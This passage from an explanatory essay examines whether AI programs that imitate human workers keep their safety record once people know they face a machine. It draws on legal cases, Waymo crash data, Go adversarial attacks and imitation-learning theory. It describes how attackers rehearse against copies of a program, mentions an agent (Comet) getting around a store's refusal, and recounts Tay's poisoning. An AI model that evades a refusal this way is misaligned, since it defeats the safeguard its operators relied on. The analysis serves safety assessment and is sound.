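The airline would normally have been liable for an employee's mistake too, so on this point the tribunal treated the machine much as it would have treated a person. But a machine can carry warnings about errors that a human researcher would not, and these can weaken a legal claim. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the program's warnings meant that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken its output as fact. The court also found no proof of fault or damage.

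These rulings affect what customers risk when they believe a program. If the business has to honour the program's statements, customers can rely on those statements as they relied on the clerk's. If a warning can defeat their claim, they have more reason to check the answer or ask to speak to a person.

Programs can also make claims easier to prove. Moffatt had a screenshot of his chat, whereas someone who had telephoned the airline might have had only a memory of the call. Suppose a telephone worker and a program that imitates her each make one false promise per thousand calls. Customers can prove 20% of her false promises but 90% of the program's, because the program keeps transcripts. Replacing her with the program would then raise provable claims from 0.2 to 0.9 per thousand calls, or 4.5 times as many, even though customers are told the same things.

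Claims about a program can also be combined, as in *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software screens job applicants for employers, alleging discrimination. In 2024 a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed and declined to distinguish software that makes decisions from people who do. In 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age-discrimination claim, because they were challenging the same screening system. Applicants rejected by a hundred recruiters with different habits would have found it harder to bring one case. A copy of a biased recruiter could therefore expose its owner to a much larger claim than the recruiter did, even though the law and the bias are the same.

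### Sanctions on every copy at once

Regulators can also act against all copies of a program at once. As Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026), California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

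A person who did the same would face a ticket, or a criminal charge for disobeying an officer. California generally presumes that a driver who collects four points within twelve months is negligent, and can suspend her licence. Most moving violations count for one point. Her punishment would not affect other drivers' access to the freeway.

The difference in treatment is reasonable. One person's mistake says little about how her neighbours drive, but cars that run the same software may all make the same mistake at the next closure. It does change how often a sanction stops the work. If each of N copies has a probability q per day of causing an incident, independently of the others, and one incident stops them all, then

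probability of a shutdown on a given day = 1 − (1 − q)^N

With 1,000 cars and a q of one in 10,000, this is about 9.5%, compared with 0.01% for a person who answers only for her own mistakes. If the cars tend to fail together, as they did at the construction closure, shutdowns will be rarer but each will follow a larger incident.

A shutdown can itself be a bad event. A shop that suspends one of its three clerks still has two who can warn customers about a faulty kettle. But if the shop relies on a program instead, and a bank or email provider suspends that program, nobody receives a warning until a person takes over. An assessor who counts only the program's mistakes will miss this harm.

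The sanction also changes which human baseline is relevant. Waymo's cars were still carrying passengers on city streets a week later. As long as they stay off freeways, an assessor should compare them with people driving on the same streets, because freeways and city streets have different accident rates.

### The careful and competent driver

Some laws hold machines directly to a human standard. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for Britain's roads to be safer overall than they would be without them.

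This standard is higher than the typical driver's. British law treats driving as careless if it falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver, and many real drivers sometimes fall below that. A perfect copy of the average motorist would fail the standard because it would reproduce the lapses of tired and distracted people. The Act requires results as good as a careful person's, so a car could meet the standard while driving unlike any person.

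United Nations Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads, combines the two approaches. It forbids the system to cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. To help decide what is preventable when another car cuts in, its guidance models a competent and careful human driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking and 0.6 seconds more to reach full braking. At 60 km/h, this driver's car covers about 19 metres before it starts to slow. The system must avoid any collision the driver would have avoided, but it doesn't have to copy the driver's delays.

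The regulation also sets some rules for how the system drives. At 60 km/h, for example, the system must normally stay at least 1.6 seconds behind the car in front. Many people drive closer than that, so a system that copied them faithfully would break the rule.

The cut-in test fixes the other car's movements and measures how the system responds, so it can't detect a response shift. If motorists cut in more sharply because they expect a self-driving car to brake, a system could pass the test and still have more collisions than the model driver would have had among motorists who thought she was human. The British aim of safer roads overall covers this, because it includes collisions whatever their cause. Assessing whether that aim is met requires records from real roads, where others can see that the car is driving itself. Severe accidents are so rare that these records must cover a very large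 number of miles.

### When stricter treatment helps

California acted although Waymo had reported no collisions or injuries. A human driver who had caused no harm would probably have been back on the freeway the next day. Institutions that trust machines less than they trust people may stop a machine before anyone gets hurt, which can strengthen a guarantee.

Suppose the shop's bank pays the clerk's refunds immediately but holds a program's refunds over £100 until the manager approves them. One estimate from the trust game put fraud at thirteen cases per thousand under the machine label, compared with five for the clerk. If 60% of those thirteen cases involve more than £100 and the manager catches two-thirds of them, 7.8 per thousand still get through (13 × (1 − 0.6 × 2/3)), so the bank's rule removes about two-thirds of the increase.

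The bound in the theorem on bad events also holds under this kind of unfairness if the program is no more likely than the clerk to receive any of the responses that lead up to the bad event. Refusals can be far more likely for the program, as long as the bad event never follows one. Cohen and colleagues do not state this weaker condition, but it follows from their proof, because each response then contributes a factor of at most 1.

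The matplotlib case fails the condition because the attack came after the refusal. Comet fails it in another way, because it got around Amazon's refusal and returned to the store within a day. The protection is most reliable when a refusal ends the task or hands it to a person, and the program has no other route to the same result.

It also depends on the institution knowing that a machine is acting. A label that makes customers more willing to lie may also prompt the bank to hold a refund, so removing it to keep customers honest could deprive the shop of a safeguard. The shop also doesn't control the bank's rule, which the bank might drop as programs become more reliable, just as matplotlib's maintainers expect to revise their policy.

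## Allowing for opponents who can practise against the machine

A fraudster trying to cheat the shop's clerk gets only a few tries, because she remembers names, addresses and unlikely stories. He can't rehearse on an identical clerk, and a story that fools her may not fool the clerk at the next shop. If a program imitates her, he may be able to try thousands of times, practise on his own copy, and then use whatever works against every shop that runs the same program.

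### Repeated tries, rehearsal and reuse

Suppose one kind of false claim succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, whether the clerk or the program reads it. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − 0.999^n

The clerk might tolerate five attempts before she refuses to deal with him, which gives him a 0.5% chance of fooling her at least once. If he can make 5,000 attempts against the program, his chance is about 99.3%, even though the program is no easier to fool than the clerk on any single attempt.

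Part of the difference comes from how shops run such programs. The imitator in the theorems takes the whole history into account, so after forty false claims it would respond as the clerk would after forty. A program that remembers nothing from earlier conversations gives the fraudster a fresh start each time he writes. The shop could add a shared memory, but that wouldn't help if he can rent or download the same program and practise there. He could then make 5,000 attempts without the shop's copy having any record of them, whereas the clerk would remember the attempts he made on her.

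How much the practice helps depends on why the claim succeeds so rarely. If the program picks its replies partly at random and every wording has the same small chance of working, a wording that worked in rehearsal will probably fail against the shop. If one wording in 1,000 works every time, he will find it in rehearsal, and his first message to the shop will succeed. In both cases, the shop could easily miss the weakness in testing. If the shop tried 1,000 wordings before launch, there would be a 37% chance that all of them failed.

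The search is more likely to be profitable if the trick can be reused. If each rehearsal costs 2p, 5,000 of them cost £100, which is too much to spend on a single £40 refund. But if 200 shops run the same program and the trick works once on each, it brings in £8,000. A program that a supplier sells to hundreds of shops is therefore a more attractive target than one built for a single shop, even if both have the same weakness.

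If the fraudster sends his prepared message whoever is answering, the environment is still fair in the theorem's sense. But the human baseline is then the clerk's fraud rate against people who have rehearsed, and her records contain no such people. A perfect copy would fall for the prepared message as often as she would, which could be far more than once in two hundred conversations. The copy would also make the clerk easier to cheat, because fraudsters could use it to find out which lies she believes.

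### Hidden weaknesses in Go programs

The clearest evidence of what practice can achieve comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They could run a copy of KataGo on any position but could not see its internal settings. They trained an opponent, the *adversary*, in games against a frozen copy and rewarded it only for winning.

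Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against a version that chose moves without looking ahead, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo had used. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and repeated the attack. The new adversary led KataGo to surround some stones with a large ring of its own and then lose the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games against the protected version without lookahead, and 95.7% when KataGo made 4,096 search steps per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players.

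Amateur players can beat both adversaries, so neither beat KataGo by being good at Go. KataGo's record against strong players had not revealed the weakness, because strong players don't normally build such positions. The trick also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already trained newer versions on positions from the ring attack, and these never lost to the original adversary. But when the researchers trained that adversary further against a defended version, its win rate rose to 92%, using 8% as much computation as the defence had taken. Another adversary learned a different trick, which makes KataGo give away two stones for no good reason.

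For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training a defender nine times. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42% of games when the defender made 65,536 search steps per move. A newly trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 steps per move, with less than 5% of the defender's computation. Finally, the researchers built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, and it lost 78% of its games to a retrained version of the ring attack.

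The defences had some success. The newly trained adversary won only 4% of games when the nine-times-trained defender made 4,096 search steps per move. Tseng and colleagues also found that protecting a program against any one fixed attack takes little effort compared with finding the attack. But opponents don't have to stick to one attack. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), attackers of language-model agents have the same advantage because they move last and can adapt to whatever defence the developer has deployed.

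KataGo learned by playing against itself, not by copying people, so these results don't show that imitators have the same weaknesses. A perfect copy of a human player would make only human blunders, but real copies are imperfect, and an adversary that trains against one will search for situations missing from the copy's training records, such as the £20 offer in the bicycle example.

The attacks also depend on the program staying the same while the adversary practises. A person who kept losing to the same trick would change how she played, and human players find the ring attack easy to understand and defend against. A program that copies how the clerk worked last year lacks what she would have learned from being cheated this year. To find out how far a practised opponent could get, an assessor should therefore give testers a copy of the program and as much time as a real opponent would have.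 The assessor should report the success rate of the testers' best attack, because an average over all their attempts would include thousands of failed attacks that a real opponent would never use.

### Why AlphaStar and Cicero played anonymously

The developers of two game-playing systems kept opponents from practising against the machine by hiding which player it was. One system, AlphaStar, plays *StarCraft II*, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time. DeepMind (2019) trained it first on records of human games and then by having versions of it play each other. It ended up ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's official server.

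Players chose whether to take part, but did not know which of their matches were against AlphaStar. The game publisher Blizzard's announcement, *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, explains that anonymity was meant to show how AlphaStar did when people used their "usual mix of strategies", and to keep conditions the same from match to match. AlphaStar did not learn from these games, so a player who could identify it might have repeatedly probed a fixed opponent.

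The secret did not last. Scientific American reports that after 50 games, some players noticed three accounts that had each played the same number of games over a similar period. In replays, they saw actions that would be very hard or impossible for a person. DeepMind then took steps to keep the trial blind.

Cicero plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move their armies at the same time. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), by Meta's research team, reports that Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league, scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Its planner looked for good moves while staying close to a model of human play. Staying close to how people play had earlier been necessary for doing well with them in versions of the game without conversation.

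The website told its users that it took part in AI research, but did not tell Cicero's opponents that they were facing a machine in that game. According to the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the researchers withheld this because they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person. They also expected disclosure to prevent a fair evaluation, since players might favour the machine or refuse to cooperate with it. They had some evidence for this from earlier experiments without conversation, in which several players said they had tried to identify the agent in order to attack it, though they often couldn't tell which player it was. After the Cicero experiments, the researchers told everyone who had taken part that a machine had been playing.

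Hiding the machine was a sensible way to measure skill, but it deliberately created something close to a fair environment. The scores therefore don't show how either system would do among people who knew which player to target. In Diplomacy, six players could combine against a machine they had identified. Forty games would also be too few to reveal a rare weakness. If opponents found a winning trick by chance once in 1,000 games, the chance of seeing it in 40 games would be about 4%.

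### Stepping out in front of a car that will stop

Nearly everyone has some practice at judging whether a car will stop. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, by the urban planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball in Planetizen, compares crossing the road to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Today pedestrians usually give way even when they have the right to go first, because they would suffer far more in a collision and the driver might be drunk or distracted. If they knew that a car would always stop when it had room to, they could safely walk out in front of it.

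In his model, a pedestrian weighs the time saved against the risk. Suppose being hit would be 100,000 times as bad for her as waiting. She gains by stepping out if the chance that the car fails to stop is below one in 100,000. So she waits for human drivers if they fail once in 10,000 times, but steps out in front of a driverless car if she believes such cars fail once in a million times.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a danger particular to imitators. A perfect copy of a human driver would also fail to stop once in 10,000 times. If pedestrians mistook it for one of the more reliable machines and stepped out in front of it twenty times as often, it would hit twenty times as many of them as the human driver did, even though it drove in exactly the same way. The copy would do more harm because people were less cautious around it, just as the shop's program does more harm when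 customers stop checking its replies.

Drivers could press such a car too, by cutting in or pulling out in front of it. Experiments on algorithm exploitation suggest that they might feel less guilty about doing this to a machine. According to UC Santa Cruz's summary of Millard-Ball's research, always giving way could also slow driverless cars so much in city traffic that fewer people adopt them. Other researchers modelled a car that always yields to a stream of pedestrians and found that it never gets through. But cars that always give way may be good for pedestrians, and Millard-Ball thinks they could encourage neighbourhoods designed around walking.

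He told HERE's *Will autonomous cars really improve safety?* that his model is "certainly not a prediction", and the evidence from real streets is mixed. Questionnaires and video of automated vehicles suggest that some pedestrians would take advantage of a car that always gives way. But in *Ghost Driver*, a 2016 field study, Stanford researchers disguised a driver as a car seat, and pedestrians mostly crossed in front of the seemingly empty car as they would in front of any other. These pedestrians had little or no experience of driverless cars, though, and people who meet such cars every day have much more opportunity to learn how far they can take advantage of them.

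### What Waymo's crash record shows

Waymo's robotaxis provide the strongest evidence that a machine can do well among people who know it is a machine, because anyone who looks can see that the driver's seat is empty. Waymo's analysis covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% less frequent.

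The comparison group is everyone who drives there, including people who are drunk or half asleep, so the figures don't show how Waymo compares with a careful driver. Waymo adjusts for which parts of each city its cars use, but not for the time of day. It also raises the human figure because an estimated 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The comparison leaves out freeways, so it doesn't cover the construction closures that led California to bar the cars from freeways.

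An independent study, described in the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports the general result. Researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept those serious enough that a person would normally have told the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the data covered few miles, the crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

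These figures already include any change in how other people behave, because those people could see that the cars were driverless. They are therefore strong evidence against the idea that pressing by other road users makes driverless cars dangerous overall. They can't show whether people press the cars, though, because a better driver could make up for worse treatment. Waymo's cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians where human drivers would have had about 93. These counts are consistent with pedestrians stepping out equally often in front of both, which would mean the cars had about one-thirteenth as many injury crashes per encounter. They are also consistent with pedestrians stepping out three times as often in front of the cars, which would mean about one-fortieth as many.

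The improvement is smallest where the other driver has most control. Rear-end injury crashes were down by only 48%, and they make up nearly half of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars still have, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS figures, reports that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. This might mean that the drivers behind don't expect the cars to brake when they do, or just that a car can do less about a collision from behind.

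Waymo's record shows that a machine can be safer than people when everyone can see it is a machine, but it does not support the inference that a machine is safe because it acts as a person would. A car that copied local drivers perfectly, and met the same behaviour from everyone else, would have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's cars are much safer than that because they drive differently from local drivers. They also perceive the road differently. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls several kinds of sensor indispensable because cameras alone are not enough.

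We can also learn little from robotaxis about opponents who practise. Someone who cuts in front of a robotaxi gains a few seconds and risks a crash, so few people have a reason to look hard for its weaknesses. A fraudster who finds a reliable trick against a refund program gets money, can use the trick again and is in no physical danger.

### Whether to mark driverless cars

An empty driver's seat already shows that software is driving, so an outside mark matters more for cars in which a person sits at the wheel while software drives. Without a mark, a pedestrian may make eye contact with that person and think the driver has seen him, when the software will decide whether to stop. A mark could also prompt the driver behind to leave more room. The argument against marks is that people can use them to identify which cars they can pressure into giving way.

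If the car stops reliably, pressing it mostly just delays its passengers, and the case for a mark seems stronger. Hiding the software probably wouldn't work for long, since people can learn to recognise how a car drives, much as AlphaStar's opponents recognised its play. If the car copies human drivers with all their lapses, a mark is more dangerous, because it may lead pedestrians to rely on the car being more attentive than it is.

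A company could measure the effect by marking a random half of an otherwise identical fleet, but crashes are too rare to give a quick answer. If the unmarked cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the company would need about 650 million miles with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% increase. In total, that is nearly five times the miles Waymo had driven by June 2026. Counting how often pedestrians step out and other drivers cut in would be much faster, and would measure the response shift directly.

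## Repairing the guarantee or replacing it

Suppose the shop's trials show that customers treat the labelled program differently. In the invented figures used earlier, the clerk lets through 5 frauds per thousand conversations under her own name and 12 under the machine label, while the labelled program lets through 14. The shop can try to close these gaps, or it can stop relying on the figure of 5 and promise something else. Better records are a sensible first step because the shop can improve them without changing the program's behaviour or what customers know.

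### Recording the clerk behind the machine's label

The shop can have the clerk answer for a few months through the same channel and under the same notice that the program will use. Researchers call this the *Wizard-of-Oz method*, in which a person produces the responses while users believe they come from a machine. The bargaining experiment that presented ordinary players as AI used the same idea.

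The new records will contain the blunt messages, hijacking attempts and extra lies that the label attracts, along with the clerk's response to each. They also give the shop the baseline it lacked, her rate of 12 frauds per thousand. Because the demonstrations and the baseline now both come from the conditions the program will work under, the theorems on imitation can relate the program's record to hers without adjusting for the label.

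This only works if the rest of the setting matches. The program has to take as long to reply as the clerk did, and if the bank holds refunds that come from software, the clerk has to issue her refunds through the program's account.

The main drawback is the time it takes her. If the rate is 12 frauds per thousand, estimating it to within about three per thousand either way would take 5,000 conversations, or a hundred working days at fifty a day. The records also go out of date as customers get used to machines. And they leave out opponents who rehearse on a copy of the program, because there is no copy during the recording.

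### Telling customers the truth about who is writing

The usual form of the method involves deceiving people. Aissist (2026), a company that sells AI customer-service agents, recommends that the program open by introducing itself as an "AI assistant, not a person". That introduction would be false whenever the clerk was writing.

A vaguer notice, such as "you may be dealing with a person or a machine", would be true, but it would spoil the clerk's new records by making them look like her old ones. In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, players who could not tell whether ChatGPT or a person had made a decision behaved much as they did when they knew it was a person.

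The shop could instead describe the whole service: "An AI system runs this chat, and our staff write some of the replies." This stays true only if the program writes some replies during the recording period and staff keep writing some after launch. With this notice, the clerk and the program can truthfully give the same answer when a customer asks whether he is dealing with an AI, which removes most of the cases where the shop would have to override the program's imitation of the clerk. If a customer insists on knowing who wrote the last message, the clerk and the program still have to answer differently.

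However, mentioning staff has its own effect. In *More Than a Bot?*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2023) ran a field experiment with 8,966 customers of a company whose chat service combined a chatbot with human employees. They randomly varied whether the chat mentioned the employees at the start, when one stepped in, both times or not at all.

| When the chat mentioned staff | Words per customer message | Staff replies per chat | Staff minutes per chat |
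|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.12 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| At the start | 8.75 | 1.03 | 0.88 |
| When an employee stepped in | 7.21 | 1.02 | 0.90 |
| At both points | 8.90 | 1.26 | 1.05 |

Customers who knew from the start that staff might step in wrote longer messages in fuller sentences. The chatbot could handle fewer of these messages, so employees had more work. A follow-up experiment suggested that customers wanted to make a good impression on the people behind the chatbot. Another experiment, with 410 participants, found the same effect when the notice did not hint that the chatbot might be unable to answer.

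The clerk's baseline under a notice like this is therefore valid only while the shop keeps the notice. If the shop later withdraws the staff and switches to a plain AI label, customers will stop writing as if a person might read their messages, and the shop will need new records.

### Continuing to ask the clerk after launch

If staff stay in the chat, the program can also pass them messages it has no examples for. The chatbot in the field experiment answered by itself only when its software was more than 95% confident of what the customer wanted. Otherwise, an employee approved its suggested reply, edited it or wrote a new one. Employees stepped in during 60.8% of chats.

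That chatbot's replies stayed fixed throughout the experiment, whereas the imitator in the theorems learns from each answer and so asks less often over time. Unlike the chatbot, it decides when to ask by checking whether its surviving models of the demonstrator disagree. For example, a program that had learned only the rule "meet the buyer halfway" would answer a £20 offer for a bicycle with complete confidence, but one that kept all three rules consistent with the dealer's records would get three different answers and ask her.

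Cohen and colleagues describe several practical systems of this kind. One defers to the demonstrator when separately trained imitators disagree enough. Another, by Hoque and colleagues (2021), is designed to interrupt her less often, although she answers more questions in total. It starts querying her when its estimated error rises above a threshold and stops when the error falls below a lower one. All these experiments used environments that restart after a failure, but a shop's relationship with a customer does not restart.

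The handover to staff should normally be silent, because announcing it would make the environment unfair. Gnewuch and colleagues showed 120 people videos of a chat and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly they believed a human was involved. The average rating was 1.46 when the chatbot said only that it was looking for an answer, and 6.17 when it announced a human colleague.

Under Theorems 1 to 3, even without fairness, a program that asks enough questions will act as the clerk would in the conversations it actually has. In the shop's figures, continued querying could bring the program's 14 frauds per thousand down towards the clerk's 12, but not down to 5, because the program learns from her answers how she deals with liars, and this doesn't make any customer more honest. The shop regains the guarantee of matching actions, but it has to measure a new baseline.

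Querying is also slow to cover rare situations. If one conversation in a thousand contains some new trick and the shop has 200 conversations a day, the clerk sees an example every five days. A hundred examples would take well over a year.

### Training against tricks before anyone tries them

A developer can speed this up by simulating the tricks. Tang and colleagues propose two algorithms for keeping the regret gap small, so that others can gain little more by deviating under the copy than under the demonstrator. In each round of either algorithm, the developer takes a list of ways others might depart from their usual behaviour, simulates each one against the current copy, and retrains the copy to reduce its error in the case where it matches the demonstrator worst.

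The first algorithm, MALICE, uses only the demonstrator's existing records and changes how much each one counts:

weight of a situation = how often it arises under the departure ÷ how often it arose in the records

Suppose one recorded buyer in a thousand opened at £20 and the dealer walked away. Against a buyer who always opens at £20, that record gets a weight of 1,000 and the other 999 get zero, so correct answers to ordinary offers no longer outweigh a mistake on the low one. MALICE needs coverage because, if no recorded buyer had opened at £20, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero.

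BLADES, the second algorithm, requires a demonstrator who can answer questions instead of requiring coverage. Someone plays the buyer who offers £20, the dealer says what she would do, and the developer adds her answer to the training data. BLADES works even if her records contain no low offers, but she has to respond in every situation that the simulated departures produce.

Let ε be the copy's error under the worst departure, H the number of steps, and u the most that one wrong action can change the total payoff if the demonstrator then takes over. Under either algorithm, the regret gap is at most proportional to

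ε × u × H

Ordinary copying has a bound of ε × u × H / β, where ε is now the average error on the records and β is a lower limit on how often each situation appears in them. With an error of 0.001, a u of 2 and twenty steps, the bound for MALICE and BLADES is 0.04. If β is 0.001, the bound for ordinary copying is 40. Payoffs lie between −1 and 1 at each step, so 40 is the most anyone could gain in twenty steps, and the bound is uninformative. Tang and colleagues construct games showing that none of these bounds can be improved by more than a constant factor.

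The weak points are u and the list of departures. Tang and colleagues give a car crash as an example of a mistake from which even the expert could not recover. If the clerk's program sends a customer's address to a stalker, she can't repair that either, so u is large and the bound is loose. The list of departures also grows quickly. A departure is a rule that assigns an action to each combination of situation and recommended action, so ten situations and three actions allow 3³⁰ departures, or about 200 trillion. Tang and colleagues leave practical versions to future work. A developer would have to use a short list of suspected departures, and the guarantee would hold only for those.

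Even perfect success would leave the program as easy to exploit as the demonstrator, so it would not stop customers who are more willing to exploit a machine.

### When the clerk knows she is training a machine

Recording behind the label, continued querying and BLADES all rely on the clerk answering as she normally would. People may answer differently when they know a machine will learn from their answers.

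In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), people responded to proposed splits of $10, and neither side got anything if they refused. Participants who knew that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session refused more offers of $1 to $3 than other participants did, so they gave up money to make the AI fairer. In a second experiment, people refused just as often when only strangers would meet the AI. Knowing that a machine was learning from them mattered more than whether an offer came from a person or an AI, which made no detectable difference in either experiment.

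The change can also outlast the training. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the same basic result. When participants later repeated the task knowing that their answers would no longer train an AI, those who had trained one before kept their altered behaviour. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI that would respond to proposals in a later session. Accepting low offers would have earned them more at once and taught the AI to do the same, but they tended to refuse unfair ones. This suggests that they were following a sense of fairness more than a calculation, so the shop can't predict a clerk's behaviour just from what she stands to gain.

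These experiments used one game with very small sums, and the participants were not doing their usual jobs. A clerk whose manager already watches her work might have less behavior to change. But she may also be training her own replacement, which would give her a reason to teach badly that nobody in the experiments had. People do sometimes teach machines badly on purpose. Treiman and colleagues recall Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Users set out to make it racist and sexist, and it was offline within 16 hours.

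The theorems' fairness condition requires that the demonstrator's choices not depend on who wrote the earlier replies, which covers part of this problem. Suppose the clerk becomes stricter about refunds. If she is equally strict in every conversation throughout the training period, she still satisfies the condition, but her old record no longer reflects her policy, so the shop has to measure her baseline again. If she is stricter only when the program wrote the earlier replies, she violates the condition, and Theorems 4 and 5 no longer apply. The program can still learn to match her actions, provided its list of models includes a clerk who changes in this way.

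The shop can check for such changes with little extra work by mixing emails from her old records into the questions and comparing her new answers with the originals. With 400 repeated emails, a change of ten percentage points in how often she grants a refund would usually show up. Because the change can persist, the shop should also record how she normally answers before she starts training anything.

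### Changing what the program does

If better records don't lower the fraud rate enough, the shop can change the program's behaviour so that customers treat it better. In one experiment on the machine penalty, agents that looked after their own interests as well as the common good got as much cooperation as people did, while more accommodating agents got less. So a program that is firmer or fairer than the clerk might do better than an exact copy of her.

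Suppose the program asks for a photograph of every broken item, and this stops 60% of the frauds that the clerk would let through under the label. The rate of successful fraud falls from 12 per thousand to 4.8, slightly below her rate under her own name. But she never asked for photographs, so no ratio bound between the program and her can hold. The additive bound is also little help, because if 30% of conversations involve a broken item, the change could shift the probability of any event by up to 0.30.

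The clerk's record also doesn't show what harm the new rule might do. Of every thousand customers, 300 might report a broken item, and 5% of those might have thrown it away before writing. The program would then turn down about 15 people, most of them probably honest, whom the clerk would have paid. The rule may still be worthwhile, but showing that requires evidence about the rule itself, because the program no longer copies the clerk.

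The shop can use the argument from imitation again if the clerk adopts the rule first. She asks for photographs for a few months under the machine label, and the program then copies her new policy. This requires another round of recording, and it works only for behaviour that a person can carry out.

Changing the notice instead of the program might achieve something similar. Treiman and colleagues cite an experiment by Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal (2022) in which people cheated more on a coin-tossing task when reporting to a machine than to a person. Customers in the chat experiment took more care over their messages when they knew that staff might step in, so a notice that staff read some conversations might also make them more honest. Neither experiment tested this, but the shop could test it by showing the notice to a random half of its customers. It would need to budget for the extra work,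 because mentioning staff at the start raised the number of staff replies by 39% in the field experiment.

### Hiding the machine

The developers of AlphaStar and Cicero avoided this problem by not telling opponents which player was the machine. If customers are as likely to think the program is a person as to think the clerk is, then m equals h, the response shift is zero, and the environment is fair. The shop could then use the clerk's old baseline without recording anything new.

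Hiding that the actor is a machine would normally break the disclosure duty in the EU. Elsewhere, it would mean either lying to customers who ask or telling them the truth and ending the concealment. *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (2024), an early version of the study of fair agents, describes such concealment as ethically questionable. It is easier to defend in research with volunteers who have agreed to face either a person or a machine and who learn afterwards which it was.

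Concealment protects fairness better than it protects the baseline. If customers learn that the shop uses unlabelled programs but can't tell which replies come from them, m and h rise together. The environment is still fair, but the clerk's old fraud rate no longer applies to her or the program.

### Promising only matching actions

The shop may drop the old baseline and make a promise that doesn't need it. The most modest version is only that, in any conversation, the program will grant, refuse and forward requests about as often as the clerk would. Customers' feelings about machines can't make this promise false, and the shop can test it by showing the program and the clerk the same messages, including messages written to a machine.

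This promise is enough when the action itself is harmful, such as sending out a customer's address. It is much weaker against fraud, so a shop that makes it should state plainly that it does not cover losses.

### Promising safety over a stated range of responses

A stronger promise names the customer behaviour under which it holds. For fraud, the calculation is short:

frauds per thousand = lies per thousand × share of lies that succeed

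The shop might promise a limit on fraud that holds as long as no more than 40 in every 1,000 customers lie. It then has to decide what share of lies to assume. Suppose tests give these results for three kinds of lie.

| Kind of lie | Share of past lies | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| The parcel never arrived | 80% | 10% |
| The item arrived broken | 15% | 20% |
| The shop sent the wrong item | 5% | 60% |

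With the past mixture, 14% of lies succeed, so 40 lies produce 5.6 frauds. But customers who learn which lie works best will switch to it, and 40 lies about wrong items produce 24 frauds. The promise should therefore use the higher figure, unless the shop can justify a limit on how far the mixture will change. The weakness to fix is the handling of false claims about wrong items. If the shop reduced their success rate to 20%, the maximum would fall to 8 frauds per thousand for any mixture of the three types of lie.

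Such a promise needs monitoring. The shop would investigate a random sample of claims, estimate how many customers are lying, and put the clerk back in charge of refunds if the number approached 40 per thousand. The limit also covers only the kinds of lie the shop has tested. A fourth kind that succeeds every time would break the promise even if the total number of lies stayed within the range.

### Measuring results under the label

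Finally, the shop can run the program with customers, show them the real notice, and count what happens. The shop doesn't need a theory of imitation or an estimate of the response shift, because the count includes both the program's mistakes and the customers' reactions. The safety case for driverless cars works the same way.

For bad events that have not yet happened, statisticians use the *rule of three*. If n independent trials produce no incidents, the result supports a rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The reasoning is that if the true rate is p, the chance of n trials without an incident is

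(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

If each conversation independently has probability p of an incident, the chance of seeing none in n conversations falls to 5% when np is about 3. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, 30,000 conversations would therefore pass without an incident only about 5% of the time, so seeing none supports a rate below about 1 in 10,000. At 200 conversations a day, the trial would take 150 days.

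With one incident, the shop needs about 47,000 conversations to support the same claim of a rate below 1 in 10,000, and with two it needs about 63,000. It should also choose the length of the trial in advance. If it kept going until some stretch of 30,000 conversations happened to have no incidents, the 95% confidence level would no longer be accurate.

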